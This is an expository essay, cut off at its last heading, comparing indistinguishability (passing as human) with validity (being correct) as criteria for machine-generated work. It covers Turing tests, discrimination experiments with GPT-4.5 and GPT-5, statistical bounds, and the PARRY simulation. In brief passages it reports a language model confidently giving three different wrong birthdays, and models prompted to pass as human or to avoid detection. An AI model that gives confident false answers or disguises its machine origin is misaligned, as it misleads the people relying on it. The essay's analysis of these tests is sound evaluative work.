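# Indistinguishability and validity as criteria for evaluating machine-generated work

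## What the two criteria ask

Indistinguishability and validity are two criteria for judging machine-generated work. Work meets the first if readers cannot tell it from a person's, and the second if it is correct, as when a proof's conclusion follows or a program does what its specification requires. Even a short proof can meet one criterion without meeting the other, though the two are easy to confuse because work that looks competent often is.

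Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, described a program that solves elementary mathematical problems and writes up its solutions in ordinary mathematical English. One of its proofs concerns an injection, a function *f* that never sends two different elements to the same place. The program proves that anything *f* reaches from both *A* and *B* it also reaches from their overlap, or in symbols *f*(*A*) ∩ *f*(*B*) ⊂ *f*(*A* ∩ *B*), where *A* and *B* are subsets of the set on which *f* is defined. If *x* is in both *f*(*A*) and *f*(*B*), then some *y* in *A* has *f*(*y*) = *x*, and some *z* in *B* has *f*(*z*) = *x*. Since *f* is an injection, *y* = *z*. So *y* lies in the overlap, and since *f*(*y*) = *x*, *x* is in *f*(*A* ∩ *B*).

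The argument is valid, and a reader can check it in a minute. It depends mainly on the step *y* = *z*, which fails without the assumption that *f* is an injection. For example, if *f* sends both 1 and 2 to 5, with *A* = {1} and *B* = {2}, then 5 is in *f*(*A*) ∩ *f*(*B*) while *A* ∩ *B* is empty. A write-up that took this step without the assumption could keep almost every other sentence and would read just as smoothly.

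Work meets the indistinguishability criterion if readers cannot tell that a program wrote it. Ganesalingam and Gowers tested this twice. For each of five problems, they posted three write-ups on Gowers's blog in random order, one by a program, one by an undergraduate and one by a PhD student. They asked readers to comment and to give points for clarity and style, without mentioning a computer. Nobody voiced any suspicion, though readers preferred the human write-ups for most of the problems. A second post disclosed that a program had written one of each three and asked readers to vote on which. Each problem drew at least 300 votes. Roughly half the voters picked the right one, and a little under half of those said they were certain. Blind guessing among three candidates finds the program at most a third of the time, so readers who knew to look for it did better than chance.

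None of those votes bears on whether the proof follows. Had every voter spotted the program, *y* would still equal *z*.

### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing made famous the idea of judging a machine by its resemblance to people. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the imitation game, a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, puts questions to the other two and must decide from their typewritten answers which is the woman. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore judged against the interrogator's error rate in the original game between two people.

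Turing proposed the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?". Answering that question requires defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions come from common usage, the answer comes from something like an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. People can play the game and count how often the interrogator is wrong. Typewritten answers also hide voice and appearance, which Turing considered irrelevant, so the interrogator can judge only intellectual capacities.

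Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, reads Turing's paper partly as a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who warned in 1949 against attributing qualities of mind to electronic machines. On Pantsar's account, Turing chose human-like behaviour because experimenters can test for it, and perhaps cannot test for other kinds of intelligence. Turing recognised that this choice could exclude a machine that does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He noted that slow and faulty arithmetic would similarly give away a man who posed as a machine. He called this objection to his test very strong, but set it aside because he thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play the game well.

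Versions of the game differ in what the interrogator knows. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator knows that one player is a person and the other is a machine. Pantsar contrasts this with the game that Turing described first, according to the philosopher Susan Sterrett's reading of the 1950 paper. In that game, the interrogator is trying to identify the woman and need not know that a machine is playing. The two blog posts suggest that this difference matters. Readers who had not been told about the program did not suspect its proofs, but when readers knew, about half the votes picked those proofs as the machine's.

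Most AI research did not test for indistinguishability. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) divided behavioural tests of AI systems into human discrimination, problem benchmarks (collections of tasks with a score) and matches between systems. Benchmarks were very common, and human discrimination was unusual outside the Turing test and its variants. Where each task has a right answer, a benchmark score measures how often a system's work is valid.

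### Which judges, which people

A system meets the criterion of indistinguishability if a stated group of judges cannot tell its work from that of a stated group of people. The term means very little unless both groups are named.

The result of an indistinguishability test may depend on who the judges are. Turing wanted a jury of people who were not experts about machines, as Pantsar recounts from a 1952 radio interview, and specialists might well have reached different verdicts. Ganesalingam and Gowers conceded that their poll could not show whether the program would fool mathematicians in particular, since anyone could vote. Halfway through the poll, a link from the programmers' site Hacker News doubled the number of votes in a couple of hours. The proportions hardly changed, but nobody could have known beforehand that they wouldn't.

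The result of an indistinguishability test also depends on which people the machine is compared with. In 2014 a third of the interrogators in a Turing test took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human. Its makers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, so that interrogators could attribute odd answers to his age and his English. At most, the result showed that the chatbot resembled a boy writing in a foreign language. Kabbach (2025) argues in *Normality and the Turing Test* that, for Turing, the proper comparison was always with average people, including the mistakes they make. If so, aiming for flawless spelling makes a machine less like the people it should be compared with.

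### Five standards of validity

A piece of work is valid if it meets the standard for its kind, and these standards vary a good deal.

| Kind of work | It is valid when | An invalid item that looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | every step follows from the assumptions or from earlier steps, and the last step is the claim | the argument above, for a function that is not an injection |
| Factual claim | things are as the claim has them | a definite date of birth, on the wrong day |
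| Program | it does what its specification requires, for every input the specification covers | a sorting routine that silently drops duplicates |
| Empirical study | its data and methods support the conclusion it draws | a drug trial in which the healthier patients chose the drug |
| Measurement | the reading lies within the stated error of the quantity in question | a bathroom scale that gives the same reading every time, two kilograms too low |

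This use of "valid" is broader than the logician's, in which an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Validity also differs from having a true conclusion, since a bad proof can end in a true theorem and a careful study can support a false claim because it drew an unlucky sample.

Failures are clearest in factual claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers are fine as text, but they are wrong, since the real date is in autumn.

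A standard has to be stated before anyone can apply it, and people can disagree about which one is in force. Problem 728 in a public collection of Paul Erdős's mathematical questions concerns how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof produced by two AI systems. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem's published wording as vague and Erdős's intention as unclear. Participants in the problem's online forum agreed on which version counted as the problem and classed Barreto's result as partial, because the proof was valid but proved a different statement. Two days after the first announcement,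 the same two systems had produced a formal proof of the agreed version.

Validity is also relative, but in a different way from indistinguishability. Once the forum had settled on the statement to be proved, nobody's opinion of the proof's style could change the verdict, whereas a verdict on indistinguishability consists of the judges' opinions.

Forum participants also wanted to know the proof's provenance, that is, who or what had produced it. For a while some believed that the second attempt had used a human observation, which would have undermined the claim that AI had solved the problem autonomously. Barreto explained that it had not. The question mattered for the history of the subject but not for the mathematics. A proof can also have several contributors. The published account is based on a version that the mathematician Boris Alexeev obtained by running Aristotle on its own proof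 to simplify it. ChatGPT drafted much of the English, and Sothanaphan checked and substantially rewrote it.

### Systems and single items

The program that Ganesalingam and Gowers built ended most of its proofs with the words "we are done". A reader can't tell from one such ending whether a program wrote the proof, because plenty of people write that too. Five such endings in five proofs are much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a human author ends one proof in five that way, independently each time. The chance of five in a row is then 1 in 3,125. Many voters noticed the pattern, which gave the program away even though no single write-up showed it.

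Indistinguishability is therefore a property of a system's output as a whole. Suppose a machine prints the same page of Jane Austen every time. An expert would find no fault with the page, but anyone who saw three copies would realize that the source was not a novelist.

A single item can be valid on its own. Kalai and colleagues split a set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, regardless of where each text came from. In their set-up, a language model is a probability distribution *p* over the whole set. It has an error rate, *p*(*E*), which is the probability that a text drawn from it is an error, but it is not itself true or false.

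It is hard to infer either criterion from the other, because indistinguishability concerns the source of a work and validity concerns the work itself. Someone reading a proof wants to know whether that proof is valid. Learning that its source is indistinguishable from a graduate student does not settle this, because graduate students make mistakes.

### The four combinations

The two criteria can be compared only if both apply to systems, so a system counts as valid here if its items nearly always meet their standard. A system can then be valid, indistinguishable, both, or neither, and all four cases occur in ordinary life.

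A dental practice's booking software texts a patient to confirm an appointment on Tuesday at ten. The message is indistinguishable because the receptionist would have sent the same words, and it is valid because the appointment is on Tuesday at ten.

A hotel's chat assistant sounds just like the front desk when it tells guests what time the pool closes, but it is often wrong by an hour. Its answers are indistinguishable from a clerk's but frequently invalid. This is the troublesome combination because guests can't tell from the wording that an answer is wrong.

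A pocket calculator instantly gives the square root of 7 to ten digits. The answer is right, but nobody would take it for a person's work. Some recent mathematics may also be valid but distinguishable from human work. In *Upadek cennego archiwum*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, mathematicians complain of AI-generated papers that solve a known problem correctly but explain the solution so poorly that people struggle to follow it.

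Finally, work can be both distinguishable and invalid, like machine-translated assembly instructions that no native speaker would write and that swap left and right. These do less harm than they might because buyers learn to distrust them. A scientific example is a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. In Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026), an editor gives this as an example of what had begun to arrive at arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review.

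### Why the question arises now

Even a paper like that, which can be rejected at a glance, needs someone to look at it. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to The Insider (2026). The 2026 figure is about 1,300 a day, for between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, saying that AI tools had removed the practical limit on how much one person can write. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that the October total was higher still, at 42,000. These figures don't separate machine-written papers from the rest, and arXiv permits the use of AI if authors disclose it. Even so, it is hard to think of another cause that would double submissions in two years.

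Quantity matters more when bad work no longer looks bad. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 and used word statistics in the abstracts to identify those that a language model had probably helped to write. They scored each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and took publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough sign of quality. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

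The evidence is weak in places because the detector is imperfect, the study is observational, and some of the preprints had only a few months to get published. But the finding fits a simple explanation: elaborate prose used to take effort, so it was a weak sign of the care behind a paper, and authors can now produce it with a language model without that effort.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, suggests that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. This counts against editors marking work down just because a machine helped write it. The paper also warns that treating such writing mainly as a detection problem can obscure how the assistance affects clarity, citation and authorship.

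## What a discrimination test measures and what a pass guarantees

In a discrimination test, judges try to tell human work from machine work. Their success rate is evidence of how closely the two resemble each other. Under certain conditions, it also puts an upper bound on how often the machine's work is invalid, but real tests rarely meet those conditions.

### How a test works

An experimenter starts by choosing the human work that the machine has to match. In *Human or Machine?*, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could write game-theory problems for undergraduates. They collected about 150 problems from instructors at Berkeley, Columbia, Harvard, Penn and Yale. GPT-5 wrote more than 100 problems from a short prompt and more than 100 from a long one, which included an instruction to write problems that an expert would mistake for a professor's. Another model,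 Gemini 3.0 Pro, then rewrote every problem in the same style, so that judges would have to rely on content. Gemini also wrote all the solutions.

The judges were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in game theory. Each saw 40 problems, one at a time, and classified each as human-written or machine-written, earning 50 cents for every correct answer. Some saw the solutions and others did not. Half the problems in each version of the experiment were human-written, so guessing would give 50%, and the judges were right 50.9% of the time on average. The best judge got 70% right and the worst 30%, which is about the spread to expect if all 67 had guessed.

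Accuracy has to cover both kinds of item, because a judge who calls everything human gets every human item right without distinguishing human work from machine work. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and a few AI ones, on tasks such as captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation. Its score is ½[*p*(H|H) + *p*(M|M)], where *p*(H|H) is the share of human items that judges call human and *p*(M|M) is the share of machine items that they call machine-made. For captions, these shares were 67% and 46%, for a score of about 0.57. Judges called most of the machine captions human, but they called even more of the human captions human, so the score is still above 0.5. Conversations gave about the same score, and word associations gave 0.53.

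Some experimenters show judges one human item and one machine item together and make them choose. This prevents a judge from calling everything human, but it also allows comparison, so scores from pairs and from single items don't mean quite the same thing. The wording of the question can also matter. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave 1,920 people a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from GPT-5. Some were asked to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. Although these tasks are logically the same, sensitivity, a measure on which guessing scores 0, was 0.77 when people looked for the AI and only 0.27 when they looked for the human.

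### Live questions and transcripts

Judges who can ask their own questions often do better than judges who only read. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the original interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time in the same conversations. The two groups came from different populations, which may explain part of the gap. But an earlier version of the study by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) found a similar difference. Readers of fixed conversations did only a little better than guessing, while judges who questioned GPT-3.5-Turbo and a person side by side were right every time. The live judges could also choose the topics and ask about things like age and family.

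Newer models have passed live tests. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave each judge five minutes to chat with a person and a model at once. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a replication in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, even with fifteen minutes per conversation.

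Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions for the three-player game as closely as they could and got nearly the opposite result. Only one participant mistook the language model for the human, and they conclude that claims of a pass are premature. Their protocol is probably not the only reason for the difference, since results depend heavily on the model and its prompt. The persona alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%.

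A result of 73% is a pass because the judges identified the machine less often than they would have by guessing, but it does not mean the machine and the people were alike. If every judge had given the opposite answer, they would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained a good deal of information about which player was the machine. Similarly, the students in the 2024 experiment called the best version of GPT-4 human 78% of the time and real people human 58% of the time. If the transcripts had been indistinguishable, these two figures would have been about equal.

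### Why 50% does not prove that there is no difference

A score close to 50% means that these judges did not detect a difference in this number of trials. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to beat chance, since language models learn from much less Finnish than English. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which was the criterion they had set beforehand.

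Under this rule, a small experiment makes passing easier. With 36 games and no undecided verdicts, judges would have needed at least 24 right answers for a significant result. If they could pick out the human 60% of the time, they would reach 24 in only about one experiment in four, and the machine would pass the other three. The actual Finnish result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 68%, if an undecided verdict counts as half right.

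More verdicts narrow this range. An experiment needs about 780 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%, and nearly 20,000 to detect 51%. No number of verdicts can show that accuracy is exactly 50%, so an experimenter can only decide how large a difference from 50% would matter and collect enough verdicts to rule out a difference that large.

Extra verdicts don't help much if the judges look at the wrong things. In 23 rounds of the Finnish test, judges explicitly treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They did not know that ChatGPT could write colloquial Finnish well. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were more accurate than other judges at recognising AI responses, while gender and education made no significant difference.

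An experimenter can check that judges are trying by including a machine that should be easy to spot. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and judges took it for the human only 23% of the time. The judges therefore weren't guessing at random throughout, but they might still have missed anything subtler than a crude chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues tried to find out whether a weak score comes from the texts or from the judges. They measured twelve features of each answer, such as its length, punctuation and typos, and trained a simple statistical model to tell which answer in a pair came from the machine. It was right for 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of pairs with GPT-5. So the information was there. GPT-5 used it well when it acted as a judge, with a sensitivity of about 2 under either wording of the question. People made poor use of it. They still relied on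 length, which had given GPT-4 away but was no longer much help against GPT-5. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the gap was also large for word associations, where an AI judge recognised 91% of the machine responses and people recognised 47%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*

The game-theory problems are a similar case. Golub and colleagues pooled all 2,680 verdicts and compared them with randomly shuffled labels. Fewer than 2% of the shuffles matched the verdicts as well as the true labels did (*p* = 0.014). The researchers concluded that the judges had collectively detected a difference that no single judge could.

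That result is weaker than it looks. The shuffled labels matched the verdicts 48.8% of the time on average rather than 50%, apparently because the pooled collection has three machine items for every two human ones and the judges leaned towards answering "human". But each judge had drawn from an evenly split collection, so 50% is the fairer benchmark, and 50.9% is less than one standard error above it. None of the three versions of the experiment gave a significant result on its own.

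A classifier, a statistical model that sorts problems by source, gives better evidence that the two groups of problems differ. Golub and colleagues gave it nine measurable features, and it sorted new problems with 67% to 70% accuracy. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. Professors' solutions had 2.27 words for each word of the problem, against 1.96 for GPT-5 with the short prompt and 1.66 with the long one. The long prompt, which told GPT-5 to avoid detection, moved this ratio further from the professors'. A student would notice nothing odd about any one of these problems, but a class given only GPT-5's problems would practise on a different mix from the one professors would set.

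### What perfect judging would guarantee

The best possible judge would use every difference between the two sources. *Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how much there is to use. If *H*(*y*) is the probability that the human source produces item *y* and *M*(*y*) is the probability that the machine does, then, in the form that Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, use,

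TV = ½ Σ |*H*(*y*) − *M*(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible items. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item.

Suppose a program's proofs differ from people's only in how often they end with "we are done", which is 30% of the time for the program and 20% for people. Then TV is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. If a judge sees one proof, equally likely to come from either source, the best strategy is to answer "machine" if the phrase is there and "human" if it isn't. This strategy correctly identifies 30% of the program's proofs and 80% of people's, for an average accuracy of 55%.

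In general, the best judge names whichever source is more likely to have produced the item. The chance that item *y* comes up and the judge is right about it is half the larger of *H*(*y*) and *M*(*y*). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Adding this up over all items, with each set of probabilities summing to 1, gives

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

It follows that the machine's error rate lies within TV of the human one. Let *e*<sub>H</sub> be the share of human items that are invalid, and *e*<sub>M</sub> the share of machine items that are invalid. Suppose a judge recognises every invalid item and answers "machine" for those and "human" for the rest. The judge is right about a share *e*<sub>M</sub> of the machine items and a share 1 − *e*<sub>H</sub> of the human ones, so the judge's accuracy is (1 + *e*<sub>M</sub> − *e*<sub>H</sub>)/2. No judge's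 accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2, so *e*<sub>M</sub> − *e*<sub>H</sub> is at most TV. A judge who gives the opposite answers shows that *e*<sub>H</sub> − *e*<sub>M</sub> is also at most TV.

If people make errors in 10% of their work, the possibilities are as follows.

| Best judge's accuracy | TV | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | exactly 10% |
| 51% | 0.02 | 8% to 12% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0% to 20% |
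| 60% | 0.20 | 0% to 30% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0% to 50% |

Even in the first row, a pass guarantees only human reliability, with one item in ten invalid. The bound is less reassuring when people make fewer errors. If people err 1% of the time and the best judge is right 55% of the time, the machine could still err up to 11% of the time, eleven times as often as people.

The bound holds only if validity depends solely on what the comparison includes. A program could produce laboratory reports with exactly the same probabilities as human chemists without ever running an experiment. TV between the two sets of reports would be 0, but only the chemists' reports would describe measurements that somebody made. To detect this difference, the experimenter would have to compare the laboratory records as well as the text.

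TV also applies to one item at a time, and small differences add up over many items. Ponde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that enough independent samples can separate any two fixed sources that differ. For example, suppose a judge identifies the source of a single item correctly 55% of the time, whichever source it comes from. If the judge sees 401 independent items from one source and goes with the majority of those verdicts, the judge will name the source correctly about 98% of the time.

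### What a real panel's score guarantees

The best possible judge would do at least as well as any real panel, so a panel's accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. If a panel is right about a share *a* of single items, half of them human, then TV is at least 2*a* − 1. (If *a* is below one half, reversing every verdict gives a lower bound of 1 − 2*a*.) The bound on errors requires an upper bound on TV.

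In the game-theory experiment, the classifier reached 70% accuracy on the problems from the long prompt, so TV for those problems must be around 0.40 or more, allowing for sampling error. Treating the judges' 50.9% as the best possible accuracy would instead give a TV of about 0.02, and GPT-5's problems would then have to be faulty almost exactly as often as the professors'. With the larger TV, the error rates need not be nearly equal, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5's problems are worse. A short solution isn't a mistake, and Golub and colleagues stress that their test measures distinguishability, not quality.

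A real panel's score can bound only the differences that its judges can detect and use correctly. Suppose judges who know no algebra compare a program's proofs with a mathematician's. The program might omit a necessary assumption every time, like the one about injections in the previous section's proof, and the judges would still score 50% if the wording looked the same to them. With such judges, a pass sets no limit on the program's error rate. A version of this problem arose in the early trials of PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient.

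Intermediate cases, in which judges recognise some kinds of error but not others, are probably more common. If a panel notices wrong arithmetic but not unjustified steps, a pass can limit how much the machine's work differs from the work it is compared with in arithmetic errors, but not in unjustified steps. Readers therefore need to know which errors the judges can recognise before they treat a pass as a sign of reliability.

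Judges who can recognise every error don't need a discrimination test. Suppose a program errs 20% of the time, people err 10% of the time, and their work doesn't differ in any other way. In a discrimination test, these judges would identify the source correctly 55% of the time, and an experimenter would need about 780 verdicts for a good chance of telling that from guessing. If the judges instead looked for errors in 100 of the program's items, they would find about 20 and could put the error rate between roughly 12% and 28%. They also wouldn't need any human work for comparison.

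In existing AI systems, the ability to pass a discrimination test seems largely separate from the ability to perform tasks well. Zhang and colleagues found that success at imitation had minimal correlation with conventional measures of AI performance. Their tests did not score answers for correctness, and some tasks had several equally acceptable answers. For example, two people can name different objects in the same photograph and both be correct.

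### Can judges sense errors that they cannot state?

Someone who trusts discrimination tests might reply that this underrates judges, because experienced ones may react to errors they would miss if asked to list them. A mathematician can feel that a proof is off before finding the faulty step, and an editor can distrust a paper without being able to say why. If so, a pass would still have some value even when the judges can't check validity explicitly.

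Some evidence suggests that judges use clues they cannot name. Zhao and colleagues asked people to explain their choices and compared the explanations with the features that predicted those choices. When people looked for GPT-5's answer, the features they named matched the predictive ones no better than chance. When the game-theory judges could see solutions, their verdicts with medium or high confidence were right 53.4% of the time. That is about two standard errors above 50%, so the judges may have picked up something, though not much.

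But neither experiment shows that people sense errors. Zhao and colleagues used only correct answers from people and the models, so their judges were not responding to wrong answers. Two sources can therefore be easy to tell apart even when their error rates are the same.

A second difficulty is that a judge who senses an error still has to decide whether a person or a machine made it. According to Dolan, judges in the three-party tests tended to choose "human" when a player made small typos or seemed not to know about a topic. A judge with this habit who sensed a mistake in a machine's answer might take it as a sign of a person, and the machine would then do better on the test because its answer was wrong.

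The reply is still partly right. If particular judges have a record of distrusting invalid work more than valid work, their hunches are evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that they distrust invalid work divided by the probability that they distrust valid work. But the natural way to use their hunches is to ask whether something seems wrong with the work. If they are asked who wrote it, they also have to guess about the habits of people and machines, and the Finnish judges show that this guess can be far off.

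### Comparing forecasts with what happens

Another kind of indistinguishability test uses no human work. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares programs' forecasts of the probability of an event, such as rain tomorrow, with real outcomes.

A distinguisher takes the place of a judge. It is a procedure that receives a case *x* and an outcome *o* and outputs "real" or "simulated". The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss that comes up "yes" with the forecast probability *p*(*x*). *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) fixes a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε. The forecaster passes if, for every distinguisher in the class, the probability of outputting "real" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

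For example, a forecaster might announce a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 50% of days in the winter half of the year and 10% of days in the summer half. The forecast matches the yearly average, so a distinguisher given only "wet" or "dry" cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones. A distinguisher that is also given the season can output "real" only for wet winter days, which make up 25% of the real outcomes but 15% of the simulated ones. The difference is 0.10, so the forecaster fails if ε is smaller than that.

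Dwork and colleagues arrange these tests in a hierarchy that becomes more stringent as distinguishers get more access to the forecasting program. They show how to construct forecasters that pass at every level, and prove lower bounds on how complex forecasters must be to pass the more stringent tests.

As with a human panel, a pass covers only the differences that the chosen distinguishers can detect. A forecaster that always says 30% passes as long as no distinguisher takes the season into account. But the benchmark is the weather, so resembling a human forecaster does not in itself help a program pass. If the town's forecasters always exaggerate the chance of rain in winter, a program could copy them perfectly and pass a discrimination test against them. It would still fail the test against the weather, with a small enough ε, once a distinguisher took the season into account.

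## PARRY, the simulated patient that passed, and its random version

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford built PARRY, a program that plays a paranoid patient in a typed interview. They tried to validate it by asking experts to distinguish it from real patients, and the experts couldn't. Then the researchers tried a version that ignored every question and replied at random, and psychiatrists couldn't distinguish that from real patients either.

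### How PARRY chose a reply

Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) introduced PARRY in *Artificial Paranoia* as a working theory of paranoia. They designed it on the assumption that a paranoid person searches every remark for hostile intentions before doing anything else, which people in ordinary conversation don't do.

The interviewer types one sentence at a time. The program compares it with stored word patterns and classifies it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. A malevolent sentence may inflict mental harm by humiliating the patient ("You are mentally ill") or trying to control him ("You belong in a hospital"). It may also be a physical threat, such as a mention of electric shocks or a question about whether the Mafia knows where he is.

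Next, the program adjusts three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust. Mental harm raises anger and a physical threat raises fear. Mistrust depends on the other two, so it rises in both cases. All three fall after a benevolent or neutral sentence.

The program then picks a reply from prewritten lists, based on how it classified the sentence, the current and earlier topics, and the three numbers. For example, if the interviewer has just insulted the patient, and anger is high while the other two numbers are moderate, the program picks from a list of hostile counter-attacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" If no pattern matches, the program asks what the interviewer means, continues with the topic or starts a new one.

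The researchers used two versions of PARRY. The strong version has delusions about the Mafia, and its fear, anger and mistrust rise quickly. The weak version is only suspicious, and all three rise more slowly.

### The test with transcripts

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...* (1972), Colby and Hilf assumed that a simulation succeeds when its behaviour, in some context, is indistinguishable from that of the process it simulates. They also held that describing the mechanism behind a successful simulation gives a theoretical explanation of the real process. If so, passing the test is evidence for a theory of paranoia.

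Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a paranoid patient by teletype. To avoid irrelevant questions, the researchers did not tell them that one interviewee was a program. The researchers then sent pairs of transcripts, one of a patient and one of PARRY, to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asked them which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right.

Because psychiatrists might not know what a program's mistakes look like, the researchers sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Together, the two groups were right 49% of the time, though samples this small could easily fail to show a moderate difference.

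PARRY passed a narrow comparison. According to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, only three patients took part, and one man accounted for most of the patient interviews because he took part six times. When PARRY was the interviewee, Sylvia Weber, one of its makers, read each of the psychiatrist's sentences first and retyped any that contained spelling mistakes, which the program could not handle. Nobody in these conversations was trying to expose the program. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail a stricter test, in which judges who knew both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves.

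The researchers had also asked the eight psychiatrists who did the interviews, and another 33 who read transcripts, to rate how paranoid each interviewee was on a scale from 0 to 9. Excluding ties, PARRY was rated more paranoid than the patient in 15 of 35 pairs, which is compatible with an even split. *A resemblance test for the validation of a computer simulation of paranoid processes* (Russell, Colby and colleagues, 1971) concluded from ratings of this kind that the simulation was successful.

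As a control, the 33 readers also rated interviews with patients who were not paranoid. Nearly all of those ratings were zero, so the readers weren't calling every typed interview paranoid. But the near-even split came partly from averaging the strong and weak versions of PARRY. The psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid. Colby counted this in PARRY's favour, since changing the program's settings had changed its behaviour in the direction he expected. That is fair, but these ratings are also a reason to doubt that either version alone matched the patients.

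### Random replies

*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reported the control for the human-or-machine question. The control was RANDOM-PARRY, a version of the program that picked PARRY's stored replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the researchers paired these transcripts with patients' transcripts and sent them to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 were right, again 49%.

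RANDOM-PARRY is a negative control, a deliberately invalid version put through the same test to show how often such a version passes. Psychiatrists mistook PARRY for the patient in 20 of 41 cases (49%) and RANDOM-PARRY in 35 of 69 (51%), so the likelihood ratio is about 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. Someone who heard only that a program had fooled a psychiatrist would have no reason to think that its replies depended on the questions. With so few verdicts, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.65 to 1.4, but even 1.4 would be weak evidence.

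*Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1975), a later version of the report, says the random version's success showed that the test was weak, not that the random version was a good simulation.

One likely reason random replies passed is that paranoid patients can be evasive, so an irrelevant answer looks like a symptom. Comments that the original interviewers recorded during the interviews show how this can happen. One psychiatrist, interviewing the strong version of PARRY, asked why it had brought up the underworld. PARRY asked what information the psychiatrist had on the underworld, and the psychiatrist took this for the evasiveness common in paranoia. Asked later whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, but suggested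 that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

These comments were about ordinary PARRY, from someone who did not know it was a program. Still, a reader who interprets failures of understanding as signs of illness would interpret RANDOM-PARRY's failures the same way. People had also written all its sentences to sound paranoid, so each reply was plausible by itself and lacked only a connection to the question.

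Colby (1974) argued more generally in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that judges accepted almost anything as human because nobody had systematically worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype.

### Ratings on separate dimensions

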